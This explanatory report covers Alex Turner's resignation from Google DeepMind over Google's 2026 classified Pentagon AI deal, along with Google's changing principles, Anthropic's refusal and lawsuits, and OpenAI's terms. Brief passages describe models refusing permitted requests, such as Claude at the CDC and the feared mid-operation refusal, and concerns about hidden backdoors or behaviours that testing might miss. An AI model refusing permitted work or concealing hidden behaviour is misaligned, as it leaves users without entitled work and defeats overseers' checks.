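# Alex Turner's Resignation from Google DeepMind over Google's Pentagon AI Agreement

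## What happened, and who is Alex Turner?

Alex Turner is an AI safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in June 2026 because Google had agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), published on 15 July, he wrote that the agreement had no binding safeguards against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that he had spent months inside the company trying to prevent the deal. A Google spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) defended the agreement, saying that providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

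Turner arranged his essay under dated headings, so his own steps are easy to place among the public events of 2026:

- 9 January: The Pentagon issues an AI strategy memorandum, Department of War (2026), which by Turner's reading gives AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use".
- 26 January: After federal agents kill Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, Turner starts looking for a way to end Google's sales to immigration enforcement.
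- 25 February: Turner reads that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, a rival AI company, until Friday to drop its limits on military use.
- 9 March: Turner and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, back Anthropic's lawsuit in an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders who want to inform a court's decision.
- 1 April: Turner writes to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, about his 25-page proposal for contract limits and internal oversight (the Framework).
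- 27 April: Google signs its agreement with the Pentagon, and the first report appears that night.
- 5 May: Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that staff have begun a bid to form a union.
- 9 June: Turner leaves Google DeepMind.
- 15 July: Turner publishes his essay.
- 5 August: Google announces, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis will hand over the running of Google DeepMind and that Dean will leave.
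- 21 October: Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, has also resigned.

Turner resigned in June and published his essay five weeks later, in July, so the phrase "July resignation" confuses the two events. The June date comes from the author's note under a shorter version of the essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, which he wrote for the publication Transformer. He says he had been unable to work since the deal was signed, six weeks before he left. Press coverage followed the essay and tends to omit the June date. For example, the OECD's international database of AI incidents has an entry titled *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, whose machine-written summary mentions the resignation but not when it happened.

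Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Sources differ by a day on when the news broke. Turner dates the first report to that Monday and says he learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Reuters dates the report, by the technology news site The Information, to Tuesday 28 April. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Turner worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, and late Monday evening there is already Tuesday in New York.

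### Turner's work before 2026

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to notice when a system is pursuing something else. Turner has worked on alignment since 2018, first as a doctoral student. His research page, published under the name TurnTrout, begins with side effects. Someone who wants a robot to clean a room cannot list everything it must leave alone, so Turner looked for a general penalty on actions with large consequences. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for actions that change its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. In one small test world, the system could push a crate into a corner and never get it out again. That would make many possible goals unreachable, so the penalty steers the system towards a route that leaves the crate free.

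Turner interned for several summers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded, and then did his postdoctoral work there. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Turner as a research fellow from 2022 to 2023. Russell is also one of the best-known campaigners against autonomous weapons, and Turner later asked him for help.

During his CHAI years, Turner moved from theory to experiment and popularised a technique called the steering vector. A researcher runs a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the numbers the network computes while processing each one. The difference between the two sets of numbers is the steering vector. Adding it while the model processes other text makes the output warmer without retraining the model.

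In November 2023 Turner was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team. He worked there on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt as it would if the prompt lacked some irrelevant cue. The cue might be a hint about what the user already believes, or text wrapped around the prompt to bypass the model's refusals. In the experiments, this training made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. Turner also reported that he and a colleague, Mark Kurzeja, had tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors.

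Google agreed to supply Gemini, its family of AI models, for classified use. Turner had therefore helped make the product more dependable before he came to oppose its sale. His research gave him no particular authority on procurement or the law of war, but he says he took advice from specialists in military and surveillance law for the Framework.

### Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, grew out of DeepMind, a laboratory that Hassabis co-founded and Google bought in 2014. Google Cloud, which Thomas Kurian ran in early 2026, sells computing services to outside customers, including AI built by Google DeepMind. Researchers who thought their laboratory was closed to military work could therefore find that another part of the company was selling its products to armed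 forces. TIME described this friction in 2024, when nearly 200 people inside Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations.

Turner based his campaign on these lines of authority. He thought Pichai would have to be the one to refuse the Pentagon, and guessed that Pichai would respond to a business cost sooner than to an ethical argument. That led him to Dean, one of Google's first 30 employees and a leader of the Gemini project. (Turner calls Dean the chief scientist of Google, while Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) calls him the chief scientist of Google DeepMind.) Hassabis ran the laboratory, but he had less independence than the title of chief executive suggests. He had once tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure, and by Turner's account Pichai turned him down.

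This arrangement lasted until 5 August, when Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described the move as formalising a shift away from daily management. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. Dean left to start a new company with Google as a founding investor. Turner added a note to his essay that day, welcoming Dean's departure and acknowledging that no public information tied it to the Pentagon agreement.

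### The terms of the dispute

"Any lawful use" is a contract standard that lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits. It is also written as "all lawful use" or "any lawful government purpose." For instance, if the law allows an agency to buy location records from a data broker, such a contract also lets the agency use the supplier's AI to analyze them. The standard adds no limits beyond those in the law, and Turner objected that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind.

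A red line is a use that a supplier refuses to allow, whatever the expected benefit. A company that weighs benefits against harms in each case may have a careful policy, but it has no red lines. Anthropic drew two when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and it kept to them when the Pentagon threatened its business.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Turner often uses the popular name, "killer robot". One example is a drone that patrols an area and fires on any vehicle its software classifies as hostile. The same drone would not count as autonomous if an operator approved every strike, even if software proposed the target.

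Mass surveillance means collecting data on many people who are not individually under suspicion, as when an agency records the movements of every phone in a city. AI profiling means using AI to draw conclusions about individuals from bulk data, however the data was collected. Turner's example is a system that works out from a person's records whether they dislike the government. He explains in a footnote that his concern is, strictly speaking, profiling, although he and most other people in the dispute usually talk of surveillance. The distinction matters because the clause that Reuters quotes from Google's agreement mentions "domestic mass surveillance", and an agency that already holds the data could argue that analysing it is not surveillance.

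A classified network is a government computer network for secret work, isolated from the supplier's commercial systems. According to Reuters, this work includes mission planning and weapons targeting. DW, the German broadcaster, explains that US secrets fall into three main levels (confidential, secret and top secret) and that the new AI systems will run on networks that the Pentagon labels by "Impact Level", starting at level 6. An officer using such a network to plan an air strike could ask Gemini questions. Google has not published a description of the set-up, but Turner infers from the isolation rules that neither the questions nor the answers would ever reach the company.

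### What rests on documents and what rests on Turner

The Pentagon and Google have both confirmed that the agreement exists. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg, and a Google spokesperson told the same reporters that the company had amended its contract. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* also lists Google as one of eight companies whose AI the Pentagon will use on classified networks.

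The contract is not public, so its wording is less certain. The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters repeated its report. A source separately confirmed the central phrase, "all lawful use", to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), and DW quotes a Pentagon statement about "lawful operational use" that covers all the companies. The breadth of the permission is therefore well supported. Axios also cited The Information for the finer terms, such as Google's duty to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

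Parts of Turner's account can also be checked. He has published the Framework in a generic form. The amicus brief is a court filing, and while still at Google DeepMind, Turner posted on the forum LessWrong that he had signed it and was proud of Anthropic. He organised a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. About 250 colleagues signed the petition, and he notes that the *New York Times* reported on it. A later staff letter urged Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. Turner says more than 600 others signed it, and Kanchwala puts the number at around 600 in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*.

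Turner is the only source for his lunch with Dean, his exchange with Hassabis, the silence of the two senior policy staff to whom Hassabis sent him, the assurances from unnamed managers that Google would not sign, and the praise he says legal experts gave the Framework. His two published accounts agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. In the long essay, he heads one passage "My Framework goes unevaluated", while in the shorter article he mentions "an initial review by relatively junior staff" before the senior staff fell silent. The heading is harsher than the long essay's own account, in which Turner describes talking with those junior staff, who liked the proposal and told him to expect an answer in months.

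Turner's most serious charge against a named colleague is that Dean never threatened to resign over the agreement. Turner acknowledges that this is a guess, based on his belief that such a threat would have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. But Dean could have made the threat and failed to get them. Turner declines to describe what Dean told him over lunch, so readers can judge the charge only by Dean's public conduct and the reported terms of a contract they cannot see.

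## What had Google promised about weapons and surveillance?

Google had dropped its published ban on weapons work before it signed its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Two older commitments nominally remained, but outsiders had no way to hold Google to either. One was a condition that DeepMind's founders reportedly set when they sold their company to Google in 2014. The other was a pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind and several senior people at Google signed in 2018.

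### The condition of the 2014 sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the sale agreement is not public. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*, citing TIME, reports that Google promised DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* lists the excluded uses as military and intelligence gathering, and adds that the founders insisted on an ethics and safety board to oversee their work. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, gives a narrower condition of "no weapons applications".

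If an army used DeepMind's software to schedule lorry repairs, that would break the broad version of the promise but not the narrow one. Without the text, it is also unclear whether the condition covered only what DeepMind built by itself or everything its staff later built with the rest of Google. That question began to matter in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The merged laboratory produced Gemini.

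The condition of sale may well have legally bound Google. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the founders who had asked for this condition went on to work for Google. According to Engadget, Google answered the 2024 staff letter against military contracts by citing its AI Principles, its published rules for AI work. It added that its contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Less than two years later, Google agreed to a deal with the Pentagon for classified work.

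### Project Maven and the AI Principles of 2018

Google wrote those rules after its staff revolted. In 2018 it was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The analysis fed into the military's targeting, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In April thousands of employees petitioned Pichai to cancel the work, and by June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens of employees resigned, while Nolan says several did.

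Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the AI Principles, as the Associated Press noted in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Laura Nolan, an employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that management afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, which made later protests harder to organise.

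Pichai set out seven objectives for Google's AI, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people. He then listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. One was weapons or any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai called the Principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions.

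He said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. So the company as a whole promised less in 2018 than it had reportedly promised for DeepMind four years earlier.

Kelleher called the pledge vague, and parts of it are. The weapons ban clearly covers a missile guidance system. Software that finds vehicles in aerial footage is harder to classify, because a rescue team could use the same software after a flood. People could reasonably disagree about whether the ban would have covered Maven itself. Gemini is even harder to classify. Its principal purpose is plainly not to injure anyone, but using it for weapons targeting might count as an "implementation" that directly facilitates injury. Pichai also did not say which international norms on surveillance he meant, so Google would decide which ones applied.

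Google had also imposed these rules on itself and could change them. Pichai wrote from the start that Google was willing to adapt, and by 2024 Google's *AI Principles* ended with a statement that the list of excluded applications "may evolve".

Even so, the Principles influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner credits the Principles with the withdrawal. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. The missing certifications would have been an obstacle even without the Principles.

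### The 2018 pledge

On 18 July 2018, six weeks after Pichai's post, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) at an AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promised that they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. They gave a moral reason, that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and a practical one, that such weapons would be destabilising and could start an arms race.

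More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed the pledge, according to the organiser's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). Conn names Google DeepMind among the organisations and Hassabis among the individuals. The laboratory's other co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) also lists Jeff Dean as a signatory. Turner lists two more senior figures, Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik, and notes that Dean later repeated the commitment in a public exchange on social media.

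The pledge covers fewer weapons than the AI Principles did. Conn explains that it leaves out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could have worked on Maven, where people made the strike decisions, without breaking the pledge. The pledge also does not forbid surveillance, though the signatories warned about autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems.

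The pledge does, however, cover more kinds of conduct. Google's Principles covered what the company would "design or deploy", whereas the signatories also promised not to support the trade in autonomous weapons or their use by others. The pledge doesn't define "support". If someone improves a general-purpose model, knowing that a customer wants autonomous weapons and may use the model for them, it is unclear whether that person is supporting those weapons or merely failing to prevent them. Turner considers it support, and therefore questions whether signatories could stay at Google after the agreement.

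According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), the signatories were making such a promise individually for the first time. Each answers only for their own conduct, so Dean's signature could not commit Google. The signatories said they were holding themselves to this standard because no adequate laws existed. The pledge has no monitoring body, no penalty and no procedure for withdrawing. Elon Musk also signed it, and his company xAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms before Google did.

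DeepMind's signature as an organisation came closest to a corporate promise. But when it signed, DeepMind was smaller than the merged laboratory that now builds Gemini, and Conn does not name Google itself among the signatories.

### The bid for independence

If DeepMind had controlled its own contracts, it could have kept such promises without relying on its parent company's goodwill. Its leaders tried to loosen Google's control, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

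By Turner's account, Hassabis wanted a semi-independent board so that Google's profit motive would not control any very powerful AI that DeepMind built, and Pichai refused. Turner says Hassabis then concluded that mutual trust and a role in Google's decisions were the better safeguard. It is hard to judge how much independence would have changed. A separate DeepMind might have refused to license its models for military use, but Google Brain would have remained inside Google and could have built its own. Because of the refusal, DeepMind's commitments after 2021 could restrain Google only as far as Google's management allowed.

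### The revision of 4 February 2025

Hassabis helped write new AI Principles, which he and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced on 4 February 2025 in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles replaced the earlier seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the 2018 clauses with their nearest equivalents in the 2025 text of Google's *AI Principles*.

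| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or technology that mainly serves to injure people | No ban, and no mention of weapons |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance that violates international norms | No ban, and no mention of surveillance; a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of either | Google will use "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback to align its work with those principles |
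| Harm in general | Where there is a material risk of harm, Google will proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Human control | Google's AI will be under "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight", as above |

The test of benefits against risks was already in the 2018 principles, both among the objectives and in the first of the four exclusions. The other three exclusions were bans that did not depend on the test. In 2025 Google removed the bans and kept the test, which Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes as "core" to the Principles. Hassabis may have had this continuity in mind when he told staff in 2026 that the principles had not changed. But Google had removed the weapons ban completely and softened the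 human rights clause into an aim that its procedures should serve.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users. Governments and international bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

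The first argument has some merit. A rule about a technology's principal purpose suits a product built for one job, and gives little guidance about a model that can both draft letters and help plan air strikes. But Google could have addressed that problem by banning particular uses instead of particular technologies. The argument about democracies explains why Google wanted to work with defence ministries, but not why that work had to be open to weapons, since the 2018 text already allowed other military contracts. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or surveillance in their post, so a reader who did not know the old list could not tell from it that Google had dropped anything.

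They did say that Google's terms of use would continue to forbid some things, and gave illegal use as the example. The Pentagon's later demand for AI for "any lawful use" set the same limit, but it cannot have prompted the revision, because the Pentagon issued its memorandum eleven months after the revision.

Google has kept the 2025 wording since. *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of companies' published terms, shows the clause still in place on 24 September 2026. Google calls the Principles its "north star standards" in its 2026 progress report, which PC Gamer covers in *The AI era is no longer a distant promise*.

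### How a ban differs from a balancing test

Suppose a defence ministry asks Google for software that lets a drone choose and attack its own targets. Under the 2018 list, Google only has to decide whether this is a weapon or something that directly facilitates injury. Because it is, Google refuses, however many soldiers' lives the drone might save. Under the 2025 test, Google must judge whether the benefits exceed the risks by a wide enough margin. It might still refuse, but it might also accept on the grounds that the drone would deter an invasion or that a less careful supplier would otherwise win the contract.

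The balancing test has advantages over a ban. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would be glad to have software that helps shoot down missiles aimed at a city, but a ban on weapons, read strictly, excludes it. A test can also cover dangers that nobody thought to list. Bans require judgement too, as the trouble with "principal purpose" shows.

But a ban is much easier for outsiders to check. If Google had sold targeting software in 2019, any employee could have pointed to the sentence it broke. An employee who objects under the 2025 rules has to dispute an estimate, usually without seeing the figures or reasoning behind it. The test also requires Google to know what the customer will do with the product. Turner argues that Google cannot weigh the harms of any particular use under the 2026 agreement, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network.

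A published ban also makes it easier to see when a company gives in to pressure from a customer, because the company has to break the ban or repeal it. A company that decides case by case can persuade itself that the benefits have grown, and outsiders can't tell exactly when it changed its mind. Google repealed its ban almost fifteen months before it signed with the Pentagon.

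## Why did the Pentagon demand AI for "any lawful use"?

The Pentagon gave two main reasons for its demand. Its officials said that elected government and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and they feared that a supplier's restrictions might cause a model to fail in combat. They were already pressing Anthropic to agree in the autumn of 2025, and in January 2026 they made the demand policy for every company that sold them AI.

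### The memorandum of 9 January

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set out the policy in the Department of War memorandum. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and three million civilian and military staff to have access to such models. One of his seven priority projects would build AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) He also put speed ahead of alignment, the problem Turner worked on, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

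AI companies normally sell their models under a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with them. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

Hegseth addressed this order to Pentagon officials, so it reached companies only through their contracts. He did not say what would happen to a supplier that refused, or whether officials had to reopen contracts already signed. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would legally have to meet only the standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a special, higher one. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the phrase "any lawful use" "highly unusual language".

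### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, publicly argued for the "any lawful use" standard. He took charge of the department's AI work in August 2025 and thought its existing contracts were absurdly restrictive. He complained that an officer who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to plan even a hypothetical strike would break the terms. In remarks quoted by Pirate Wires, he said such a contract belonged with GEICO, a car insurer.

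Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports Michael's argument that such limits are undemocratic. Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules, so a company that adds restrictions "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making policy without a mandate. Unlike a president who misuses AI, the head of an AI company can't be voted out. And if every supplier set its own limits, the rules for an operation could depend on which software the officers were using. Michael said that the country already had robust surveillance laws and that the Pentagon had long had rules on autonomy. He also wanted safeguards, provided that suppliers tuned them for military work.

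Michael's practical argument was that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He came to this view through three months of talks with Anthropic, which he described on a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He asked the company to imagine a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and an automatic response in space would endanger few people. Anthropic offered an exception for that case, then another when he described a swarm of drones. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account.

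The fear of failure in combat grew after US forces raided Venezuela in January and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a military software contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work, and Michael imagined it refusing a request during the next raid. He wanted several suppliers on "the same exact terms" so that the military would never depend on one.

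Michael's case is strongest when the military would have no time to ask a company for permission, as with a missile 90 seconds away. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line.

The fear of a sudden refusal is a weaker reason for changing the contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, listed the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were only written terms. The company could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A model can still refuse because of how its maker trained it, as the ordinary commercial version of Claude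 did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the remedy is to adapt the model and test it before use, because a clause permitting a request does not make the model carry it out.

The argument from democracy also applies better to surveillance than to weapons. Congress passed the main surveillance laws, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a policy that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. "Any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon set most of its own limits on such weapons, apart from those in the general law of war.

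### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the company as the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms already included both red lines when the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

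That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop all its remaining restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

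Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and a more capable model would make that problem worse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

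Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he would not let any supplier hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

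The Pentagon then sent new contract wording, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post announcing the designation and forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

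The formal letter, dated 3 March, had a narrower legal effect than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. A company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up Claude under Hegseth's post, but not under the letter. The two sides kept talking. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

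### Two courts, two rulings

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It needed two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

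Lin permanently blocked that designation in her final ruling on 27 August, MeriTalk reported. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned of hidden "backdoors". By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that officials really feared this, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and in April had discussed working with it on its new Mythos model.

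The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing certain tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

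The statutes differ, and so do the judges' views of the risk. Lin considered it important that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Katsas was concerned about the model's design, which a supplier controls each time it trains a new one. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but tests may not reveal every hidden behaviour. Even so, Anthropic had openly stated its two limits and offered to leave, which would be odd if it were planning secret sabotage.

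At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority had also dwelt on how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every supplier of large AI models, including Google.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's California victory still stood, but the other designation remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and barring it from defence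 work.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also says the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

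The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than those red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon decided that a certain kind of drone no longer needed human control, this clause would stop covering that drone. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it. The published text gives a date for Directive 3000.09, which it cites for testing requirements, but not for "Department policy" in the clause on human control.

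The first version of the surveillance clause was weak as well. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could still allow monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March OpenAI published additions that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance and explicitly cover personal data that the government buys. An agency could no longer buy Americans' location records and use OpenAI's models to deliberately track those people. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service.

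Because the text uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," it may not cover Americans whose data an agency collects by accident while watching foreigners. It also does not mention AI profiling of records that an agency already holds.

OpenAI relied on technical controls as well as wording. It would run the models on its own cloud service, keep its safety filters on and have security-cleared staff involved. These controls could let OpenAI see its customer's conduct in a way Anthropic could not. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device, which the contract does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its data link, but a drone that stays connected could, in principle, receive its targets from a distant server.

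Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press and that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He was a competitor, and he wrote it on the day his company lost its government business, before OpenAI published the March additions. But there was also unease inside OpenAI, where Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on 7 March, writing that surveillance and lethal autonomy were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

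xAI's terms are more obscure. Common Dreams reported before the deadline that xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and Michael said in early March that it had accepted "all lawful use". He did not mention any limits of the kind OpenAI had announced.

### The position this left Google in

The Pentagon was about to remove the model it relied on most for classified work, and Michael wanted several replacements. Google already held one of the $200 million contracts. That amount is small for Google, but a place on classified networks could lead to larger orders. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, so Google had a published example to use in negotiations. Michael had compared Anthropic's stance with Google's reluctance in 2018 and hoped that Anthropic would change its position as Google had.

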